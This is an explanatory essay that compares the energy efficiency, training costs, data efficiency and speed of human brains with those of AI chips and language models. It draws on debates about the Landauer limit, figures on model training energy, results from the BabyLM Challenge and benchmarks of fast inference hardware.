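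DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV is also far below what any known circuit could achieve. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even an ideal chip built with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. An 8-bit multiplication needs about four times as many, which would take 120 to 12,000 eV at 1 eV per switch. Cannell's 6,000 eV falls within this range, so his figure is plausible for conventional hardware, but it could be 50 times too high.

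**Wires.** Communication takes up much of the energy in brains and chips. Levy and Calvert estimated that it uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the cortex. For chips, Ho and colleagues give 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit FLOP and 0.6 picojoules for sending one bit across the chip. Cannell also proposed a minimum energy for communication. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses between 0.1 and 1 eV when it passes a bit to the next. He calculated that all the brain's wiring would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt at an average of 10 bits per second.

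DaemonicSigil replied that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconductors and light can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had already accepted this for light, but he considers optical parts too big for the short connections inside a chip, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil answered that these are engineering problems that later inventors might solve, whereas nobody expects to get around the laws of thermodynamics.

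In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes explains that chips lose so much energy in their wires because the wires run at the same voltage as the transistors. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable signal down a wire. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so sending the signal at 500 millivolts takes about 500,000 times as much energy as the signal needs. Tiny voltage converters beside each transistor, or switches that work at lower voltages, could avoid most of that loss. Byrnes thinks some of these approaches are sound in principle but doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

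He also rejected the tile model. When the voltage changes at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, it changes along the whole wire at practically the same time, so the wire has no row of bits to copy and erase. Another participant, spxtr, calculated that a standard coaxial cable loses about 1/200 as much energy per bit as Cannell's minimum for the same distance.

Cannell replied that coaxial cables are far too thick for a chip or a brain. He conceded that calling his minimum "fundamental" was regrettable, and now presents it as a trade-off between size and energy. His evidence is that thin nerve fibres lose about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, while thicker insulated ones lose about 20 times less, which is about as much as copper wires on chips lose. He doubts that evolution and engineers would reach such similar figures by chance. Byrnes thinks the similarity is a coincidence,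 because his own formula gives a similar loss for any chip that runs its wires at 500 millivolts.

Gietelink Oldenziel split the prize between four of the critics, as he reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). He judged as a layman and rewarded new technical arguments rather than correct conclusions. He had strongly sympathized with Cannell, but the debate made him "much more skeptical", and he thought the tile model was probably invalid.

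Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be near the Landauer limit. The nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the limit requires to send such a simple message. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to transmit roughly 5 bits. Engineers have come close to the limit only in special-purpose devices, and Riedel doubts that evolution solved a problem that engineers find extraordinarily hard.

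His doubts concern the thermodynamic limit, so they don't contradict Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines. Yudkowsky's estimate of a six-order-of-magnitude gap between the brain and the thermodynamic limit looks about right, though nobody knows how to build a machine that would close it. The brain could use anywhere from about 30 to tens of thousands of times the minimum energy for hardware that discards the energy of every switch, depending mainly on how precise a synapse has to be.

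### How much further silicon can improve

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient a CMOS chip could become if it still discarded the energy of every switch. They added up two kinds of energy for each 4-bit operation:

- Switching transistors takes the energy per switch times the number of switches. The researchers allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, which includes a margin for reliability.
- Charging wires takes the capacitance per metre (how much charge a wire holds per volt), times the wire's length, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. The researchers let the capacitance fall to as little as a tenth of today's value, and the voltage from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

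At the middle of the ranges, the two are about equal, at roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each. Current leaking through idle transistors adds little by comparison.

The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The resulting limits had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. At that limit, each operation would use about 70,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of its precision, so the equivalent limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's peak.

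This estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way (one standard deviation), which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100. Cannell's estimate for the graphics chips of 2021 was lower, at 10 to 100 times. He expected chip makers to achieve less than a tenfold gain in practice.

If a synaptic operation counts as two 4-bit FLOP, a chip at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit would do about 70 to 700 times as much computation per joule as the brain. This is evidence against Cannell's claim that the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit for conventional hardware. But the comparison favours the chip, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside its arithmetic units, while the brain's figure covers everything, including its memory. Their limit also doesn't apply to analogue circuits, optical links, reversible logic or chips that compute inside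 their memory, any of which might do better.

Chips have been getting more energy-efficient for decades, though more slowly than before. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work finding that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years.

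Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives a rate of 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which means growth of only 29% a year. Its comparison of two NVIDIA chips fits the slower rate better. The B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or growth of about 32% a year.

A 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2037 at the faster rate and 2043 at the slower one. For the range of 40 to 1,000 times, the dates run from about 2033 to 2049. These dates assume a constant pace until chips reach the limit, but progress would probably slow as the remaining improvements became harder.

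Chip makers have also gained efficiency by using fewer bits per number. The 207-fold improvement excludes this gain because it compares operations at the same precision. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 4 or 8 bits now in use.

### Efficient operations and efficient thinking

All these limits apply to a given operation. The energy needed for intelligence also depends on how many operations intelligence requires, and nobody has derived a minimum for that number.

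If someone takes 30 seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses 600 joules in that time. A chip needs a few billionths of a joule, nearly all of it to fetch the numbers from memory. Each synapse may work efficiently, but the brain needs a vast number of synaptic operations to do what a chip does with a small circuit. Nobody knows how few operations would be enough to recognise a face or plan a journey.

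One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's award post argued that FLOP and synaptic operations aren't comparable, because a computer's FLOP/s rating is the number of results it can return each second, whereas a count of synaptic operations doesn't correspond to any particular output. The commenter added that estimates of the brain's FLOP/s, such as Open Philanthropy's, are meant to show how much computing would be enough to match a brain, and that a better method might need much less.

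Cannell thinks that the brain's methods are also reasonably efficient, since the same evolutionary process shaped both its cells and its way of learning. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, one critic replied that people differ much more in cognitive ability than in how efficiently their brains use energy. If so, some brains do much more with the same power than others, and the typical brain can't be close to using it as well as possible. Cannell attributes the differences largely to what each person has learned, combined with small differences in hardware. He adds that some abilities require a longer childhood, which evolution wouldn't always favour.

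## What it costs to learn

The comparisons so far are between an adult brain and a trained model, both of which had to learn first. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in its first 20 years (20 watts times 175,000 hours). A body running on 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh in that time and 22 MWh in 25 years. The body figures are probably a little high, since a small child eats less than an adult.

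### Training energy

Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, because all of the body may help gather the information a person learns from. By this count, a person uses about as much energy in 25 years of life as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* gives a similar figure for an Arabic language model with 13 billion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as many as a forward pass, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on 150 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers assumed that each chip would sustain 100 trillion FLOP/s, so training would need 33,000 chip-hours and 22.9 MWh.

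More recent models have used far more energy. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power of each chip more than once a second, then multiplied by 2.09 to cover the servers and cooling. The final training runs took 1,947 MWh, but the whole development took about 12,300 MWh because experiments and failed runs used 82% of the computing on the main cluster. That total includes about 2,000 MWh for generating artificial training text, which they calculated from an assumed power per processor.

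Other figures rely more on assumptions. *LLM360 K2* (2025) multiplies a typical chip power of 340 watts by the running time and an allowance for cooling. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, uses logged chip-hours and an assumed 560 watts per module. *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (2025) repeats an estimate of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

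| Model | Training energy | Basis | People raised to age 20 on the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, 13 billion parameters | 22.9 MWh | Assumed chip speed | 1.3 |
| K2, 65 billion | 431 MWh | Typical chip power times running time | 25 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 1,287 MWh | Second-hand estimate | 74 |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 1,947 MWh | Measured chip power, inferred overheads | 110 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 5,000 MWh | Logged chip-hours, assumed power | 290 |
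| Olmo 3, whole development | 12,300 MWh | Partly measured, partly inferred | 700 |

Most developers don't publish such figures, according to Morrison and colleagues. The leading commercial models probably took more energy to train than Olmo 3, but we can only guess how much more.

### Altman's comparison

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman answered a question about the electricity AI needs. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the concern "fair" and urged a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power. He then said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Gizmodo quotes him adding the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived". According to *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he was complaining that people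 count the electricity for training a model but ignore what societies invest in human intelligence.

He has a point, because a fair comparison between people and models considers the energy used for learning separately from the energy used for answering. But this justifies AI's energy use only if a person's food counts as energy used for learning, and if the model replaces something that would otherwise require raising a person.

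A child uses the energy in food to grow, move and stay alive, and would need nearly all of it even without learning anything. Counting only the extra watt for effortful thinking, 16 hours a day for 20 years, would reduce the total from 17.5 MWh to 0.12 MWh. On the other hand, the 17.5 MWh leaves out heated classrooms, teachers and the fuel for growing and cooking the food. Training figures have similar gaps, such as the energy used in the engineers' offices. Manufacturing the chips probably matters less, because Morrison and colleagues roughly estimate that it accounts for 4% of Olmo 3's carbon emissions.

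Including evolution would change the result much more. If the hundred billion people who have ever lived survived for 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 × 10¹² MWh in total. Divided among the 8 billion people alive now, that is 330 MWh each, or 19 times the energy of an upbringing. But a language model also depends on human evolution, because it learns from text that people wrote and runs on chips that people designed, so this energy should be counted for both humans and models or for neither.

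| What counts as a person's cost of learning | Energy | Olmo 3's development, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for effortful thinking, 20 years | 0.12 MWh | 100,000 |
| Brain, 20 years | 3.5 MWh | 3,500 |
| Whole body, 20 years | 17.5 MWh | 700 |
| Whole body, plus a share of all past lives | 350 MWh | 35 |

The other objection is that people don't exist to answer questions. They eat whether or not a model does their work, so for anyone deciding whether to build a data centre, the electricity for training a model adds to the energy people already use. Altman's comparison is more useful for judging which of the two learns on less energy, and a person uses much less than any recent model in the first table.

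### How many uses it takes to break even

Each person has to learn for themselves, but a company can train a model once and copy its parameters onto thousands of machines. The training energy is then shared among everyone who uses the copies. If training took energy *T*, and each task takes a person energy *h* and the model a smaller amount *m*, the model breaks even on energy after *T*/(*h* − *m*) tasks.

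In the earlier comparison of energy per word, writing a 400-word page uses 6.7 watt-hours (Wh) in a person's brain, while a chatbot needs about 0.3 Wh. If Olmo 3 needed as little as that chatbot, it would have to write 1.9 billion pages to save as much energy as the 12,300 MWh used to train it. That number falls to 370 million if we count the energy used by the writer's whole body, and to about 120 million if we also include a share of the energy used in the writer's upbringing, spread over 80,000 hours of working life.

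*A Parallel Alternative* cites a report that ChatGPT was handling more than a billion queries a month in 2023. At that rate, a model with Olmo 3's training energy would pass even the highest of these break-even points in about two months, if every query replaced a page that somebody would have written. Many queries don't, because people also ask chatbots for things they would never have written. A model that took more energy to train would need proportionally more pages to break even, and a model that few people use may be retired before it breaks even.

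The same paper cites an estimate that, over a model's life, using it takes 2 to 10 times as much energy as training it. Including training would then add 10% to 50% to the energy of each use, too little to reverse most of the comparisons per word.

### Learning from a child's share of text

Noor's training used 0.55 joules per token. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 350 million words heard by college age, so a person's 17.5 MWh of food works out at 180 joules per word. Noor used about 300 times less energy per token than a person uses per word, but it was trained on over 400 times as many tokens as a person hears words.

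Young children learn language from far fewer than 350 million words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that they hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Drawing on earlier studies, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children's grammar is close to an adult's by the age of five, after about 50 million words. Even openly published language models now train on trillions of words.

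Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%, and individual people score about 90%.

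GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 challenge, has the best score in Bazin and colleagues' review, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), Pythia-410m, an ordinary small language model trained on about 230 billion words, scored 80.5%. On this test, GPT-BERT's better training method made up for having 23,000 times less text. The comparison is rough, because GPT-BERT trained on its text repeatedly and can use the words on both sides of a gap, while Pythia can use only the words before it.

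Models trained on so little text do worse on anything beyond common grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on constructions that children rarely hear. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score so far in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 challenge on a test of everyday knowledge about the world, 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

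*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test, but all did worse than both that model and people on broader language tasks. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner overall.

The fourth challenge ends with a workshop in late October 2026. On 6 May, the best BLiMP score posted in any of the challenge's three languages was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), led the multilingual track when they submitted it, but they used a larger model to summarise and translate the training text. Their model therefore benefits indirectly from far more text than a child hears.

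A model that learned as much from each word as a person does would need little energy to train. At Noor's energy per token, ten passes over 350 million words would take about 0.7 MWh, a fifth of what the brain uses in 20 years. Training takes so much energy mainly because models train on so much text, and nobody has found a way to train a capable general model on as few words as a child encounters.

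### What children have besides words

The usual reply is that children don't learn from words alone. They also see and touch the things people talk about, and their parents answer them. For this reason, *Reading Without a Reader* treats its comparison with children as illustrative.

BabyLM entrants have tried to add some of this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against the reply, since captioned photographs are a poor substitute for living at home with other people. Charpentier and colleagues also say that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

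Recordings of real childhoods come closer to a child's experience. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. The models improved acceptably on grammar as the amount of text grew, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. The transcripts leave out everything the children saw, and the recordings are short. The largest collection in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) has 4.67 million words from several children combined.

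Models also seem to use the language they are given differently from children. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia. *Children, but not language models* finds that children learn words faster the more language they have heard, while models don't speed up even when they train on speech to children. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise BabyLM, accept that models learn robust rules of language from about as much data as a human gets, though not yet in ways plausible for a human mind.

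Children may also start with an advantage. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they hear too little to work out grammar without inborn constraints on what a language can be. Some researchers say language models have refuted this. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on about as many words as a child hears still fail on the constructions that matter most to the argument, though these failures don't show that the constraints exist.

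Whatever children inherit has to fit in their DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain's synapses could store at least 59 terabytes, so evolution can't have set each synapse separately. It can pass on the brain's layout and its rules for learning, which is more like choosing a network's design than training its parameters. AI developers also search for good designs, and that search is part of the experimentation that used most of Olmo 3's computing.

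### Learning during use

A brain learns while it works, on several timescales at once. In Olin-Ammentorp's account, short-term memories form in seconds, sleep integrates new knowledge over hours, and skills build up over days to months. An experience mainly changes the brain regions involved in it. Standard training, by contrast, adjusts all of a model's parameters, and training a model only on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore usually leave the parameters fixed once a model is in use.

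Such a model can still learn from its prompt, but only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the circuits behind this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. The model loses what it learned from a prompt once that text is gone, so chatbots store notes on their users and add them to later prompts.

A model that learns from a prompt uses energy to process the same material again each time. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4o uses almost 40 Wh for each prompt that includes a 200-page manual, while a person's brain uses about 125 Wh to listen to it once. By the end of the fourth prompt, the model has used more energy than the person, who still remembers some of the manual. Storing the model's intermediate results avoids the repeated processing but takes up memory.

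Developers can also update the parameters between releases. Training Apertus 1.5 from version 1.0 took 1,100 MWh, about a fifth of the energy needed to train version 1.0 from scratch. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The biggest recent change is that models now learn a good deal by practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The final stages of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which include reinforcement learning, took 98 MWh for the reasoning version and under 6 MWh for the ordinary one. Generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, took 87% of the 98 MWh. This practice happens before release, and the model's parameters don't change when a user later corrects a mistake.

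In his 2025 review, Olin-Ammentorp found no efficient and effective way for a large language model to select which of its parameters to update. He expects this to limit machines most in unfamiliar surroundings, where they have to test their guesses and remember the results.

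## Whether machines think faster than people

Speed can mean at least four things, and the ratio between brain and machine is different for each. The parts of a chip switch about a million times faster than the parts of a brain, but it doesn't follow directly that AI will think thousands or millions of times faster than we do, as some people conclude it will.

| Measure | What it counts | Brain | Machine |
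|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Changes of state per second in one small part | Up to about 1,000 spikes | 1.4 billion clock cycles (NVIDIA's A100) |
| Latency | Time from an input to the response | 120 milliseconds for a quick eye movement | 0.06 to 20 milliseconds for one token |
| Sequential rate | Steps per second when each step needs the result of the one before | About 3 spoken words | 50 to 17,000 tokens |
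| Throughput | Total work per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP | About 10¹⁵ FLOP at peak (one H100) |

Signals also travel over a million times faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry a spike at about 100 metres per second. Signals travel at more than half the speed of light in a wire and about two-thirds of it in glass fibre. Crossing 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, takes at least 1.5 milliseconds in a nerve and about a nanosecond in a wire.

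The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using many of them at once. *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain* cites an experiment by Kirchner and Thorpe in which people had to distinguish pictures of animals from other pictures. Their eyes began to move in response after 120 milliseconds. The signal passes through several brain regions in that time, so each region has only 10–20 milliseconds, enough for each neuron to spike once or a very few times. At that pace, a brain could complete 50 to 100 steps in a row each second, with millions of neurons working in parallel at each step.

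### How much information a person handles

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on about 10 bits of information per second in almost any task. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand.

One of their examples is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. A random choice among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits, but readers can often guess the next letter of an English text, so each character carries only about 1 bit on average. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text.

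People take in information at about the same rate as they act, Meister told The Transmitter in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*. Slow fingers therefore probably don't explain the result. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, one champion studied it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

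People are slower when they have to react. In an experiment by Hick, one of two to ten lamps lit up and participants pressed the matching key. Hyman later put people's rate at 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the number of options adds about 0.2 seconds to the response.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's list of tasks runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28–45 and speech at 39. The speech figure also depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words.

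The senses take in far more information. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 1 billion, which is 100 million times the rate of human behaviour. The gap is smaller if we measure what leaves the eye. The optic nerve has a million fibres, which carry at most 100 million bits per second in total, at 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million bits per second, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, which would make the gap a factor of a million.

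The main published objection concerns movement. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of the body, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

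Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. This overestimates what the nervous system controls, because the calculation treats each group as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. The company also has a commercial interest in the question, since a low limit on human thought would reduce the value of a fast connection to the brain.

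Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains that when someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, Zheng and Meister count the choice of which face to turn, but not the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch that carry it out. Their estimate therefore measures how fast people make decisions, not how much the brain computes.

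The same method gives a rough figure for a language model. At 0.75 words per token and five characters per word, a model generating 50 tokens per second produces about 190 characters per second. If each character carries 1 bit, that is about 190 bits per second, or 19 times the typist's rate. An H100 generating 500 tokens per second across all its users would produce about 1,900 bits per second.

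People can't raise their throughput in this way, because they can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this limit is "a deep mystery", and the known demand for neurons doesn't explain it. Zheng and Meister describe a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex.

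### The argument from clock speed

The argument that machines could think much faster than people usually compares transistors with neurons. A chip runs at a billion cycles a second or more, while even a fast neuron usually spikes only about 100 times a second. If a chip needs 1,000 cycles to do the work of one spike, it can still do the work of a million spikes in a row each second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. With fewer cycles per spike, the ratio can rise into the millions.

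Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, replied that a chip cannot do anything useful in one clock cycle. An A100 chip needs about 30 cycles to reach its nearest shared memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next. Computing a layer of a neural network requires matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of weights by the layer's inputs. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

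Erdil assumed a typical large model with about 100 layers, each needing at least two matrix multiplications in sequence. The time for one token is then:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles, which allows 50 tokens per second. Batching doesn't shorten the wait, because the chip can't start on the next token of an answer until it has finished the previous one.

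Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He thought throughput was a better measure, and noted that a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have enough computing capacity to run one of those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

His calculation is a good reply to the argument from clock speed, but his conclusion is too strong. He described 50 tokens per second as not far from human reading speed. According to Xie and Alanwar, people read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or 4 a second. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so the model writes nine times as fast as a person reads and 11 times as fast as a person talks. The brain's computing capacity doesn't change this comparison, since people can't use it to write 1,000 words a second.

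The 100 microseconds is also the time for an efficient multiplication, and a chip can multiply faster if it runs less efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second. In practice, reading from memory limits an H100 to about 67 tokens per second, because it takes 15 milliseconds to read a 50-gigabyte model once, as calculated earlier. Splitting the model over several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer.

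### Faster hardware

Since Erdil wrote, some companies have greatly reduced this delay by keeping the parameters closer to the units that do the arithmetic. Cerebras' wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes of fast memory spread among these units. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses a test in which Cerebras' hardware ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at 1,500 tokens per second.

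Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, went further and built the model's parameters into the chip's circuits. Its HC1 chip can run only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. According to *Hardwired* (2026), a single transistor can store four bits of a parameter and also do the multiplication, so the chip never has to fetch its parameters. A smaller area of ordinary memory holds the text in progress and any LoRA adjustments.

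*Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (Financial Express) gives the chip's measured speed as 14,357 to 16,960 tokens per second for one user. These are the company's own figures, and nobody had published independent tests when *Hardwired* appeared, about three weeks after the chip's launch in February 2026. Taalas also claims the chip is 74 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200 on the same model, which implies about 230 tokens per second for the H200.

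The table compares these speeds with a person talking at 200 words a minute.

| Hardware | Parameters | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token | Multiple of talking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for ordinary accelerators | About 100 layers, size not given | 50 | 20 ms | 11 |
| H200, implied by Taalas' claim | 8 billion | 230 | 4.3 ms | 52 |
| Cerebras | 70 billion | 1,500 | 0.67 ms | 340 |
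| Cerebras | 8 billion | 1,900 | 0.53 ms | 430 |
| Taalas HC1, company's own tests | 8 billion | 14,357 to 16,960 | 0.06 to 0.07 ms | 3,200 to 3,800 |

Erdil's method still works fairly well for ordinary accelerators. The smaller Llama model has 32 layers, so it needs 64 multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, these would take 6.4 milliseconds, which allows about 160 tokens per second, not far below the H200's 230. The larger Llama has 80 layers, and the same method gives about 60 tokens per second. Cerebras' hardware is 24 times as fast as that, and the HC1 is roughly 100 times as fast as the method predicts for the smaller model. The estimate of 50 tokens per second therefore described the hardware of 2024 reasonably well, but it wasn't a limit on how fast machines can run.

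None of these machines comes close to a million times human speed. The HC1 comes within a factor of three of the 10,000-fold advantage in the argument from clock speed, but only when it runs a small model and its speed is compared with that of a person talking.

A high token rate also doesn't guarantee a quick answer, because many models write out long reasoning first. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the user waits 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second, about 7 seconds at 1,500 and 0.6 seconds at 17,000. A person who already knows the answer can give it in a second or two, which is faster than the model at the two lower rates. If a problem would take a person an hour and 10,000 tokens are enough to solve it, the model would finish first at all three rates.

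### Quality, size and cost

The fastest models are small, and they make more mistakes than larger ones. Erdil's post and the discussion below it describe a basic trade-off in which a model with fewer layers responds sooner, because it needs fewer sequential steps, but gives worse answers. GPT-3.5, for example, produced each token faster than GPT-4. The HC1's model has less than 1% as many parameters as the largest language models, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a machine could do the most difficult intellectual work.

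One commenter on the post argued that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Chess is a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. IBM's Deep Blue matched Garry Kasparov at normal speed, but it needed a supercomputer. The first AI system to match people at a difficult task may also be slow or very expensive, even if later versions are much faster.

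Speed can also be used to get better answers. Gwern suggests running ten copies of a fast model in parallel and keeping the best answer. He thinks this could match a model ten times as large. It works best where a computer can check the answers, such as by running tests on a program. For an essay or a business plan, something still has to judge which of the ten is best.

Larger models need much more of this fast hardware. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would fill the on-chip memory of 23 Cerebras wafers, or 125 chips at the HC1's density. When Taalas launched the HC1, it planned a mid-sized reasoning model for spring 2026 and a system of several chips for the largest models by winter. AMD bought Taalas in August. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) presents the design as a way around limits on memory bandwidth and power.

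When a model is spread over many chips, the distance between them can limit its speed. A commenter on Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, and calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Such a model might run a million times as fast as a brain. A reply pointed out that 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a network with as many connections as a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so no signal could cross such a machine more than about 300,000 times a second.

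The commenter answered that engineers would divide the machine into thousands of small chips and put the circuits for each layer close together. Most signals would then travel only a short distance, but some would still have to travel between groups of chips. If a signal had to cross 100 metres of glass fibre for each of Erdil's 200 multiplications, the travel time alone would be about 0.1 milliseconds per token. That makes almost no difference to a machine that takes 20 milliseconds per token, but it would keep a model of that size below 10,000 tokens per second, which is slower than the HC1.

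Companies have also had little reason to buy the fastest possible machine. The same commenter expected nobody to build the million-fold version, because a slower system that many users share does more useful work per chip and per watt.

Taalas claims that its chips avoid this trade-off, at 0.75 cents per million tokens compared with 20–49 cents on ordinary accelerators. The chips are less flexible, however. The company says it can put a new model on a new chip in about two months by changing two of the metal layers, but a chip already in use stays tied to its old model. The chips may suit a company that answers millions of similar questions a day with one model, but they would be a poor choice for anyone who always wants the newest model.

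In the Cerebras test, the model took about 1.5 seconds to finish a programming task. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut this to 10 milliseconds. Developers could design programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorten the model's written reasoning, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Engineers could build the model's parameters into the chip, or cool the chip better so that it can run at a higher clock speed.

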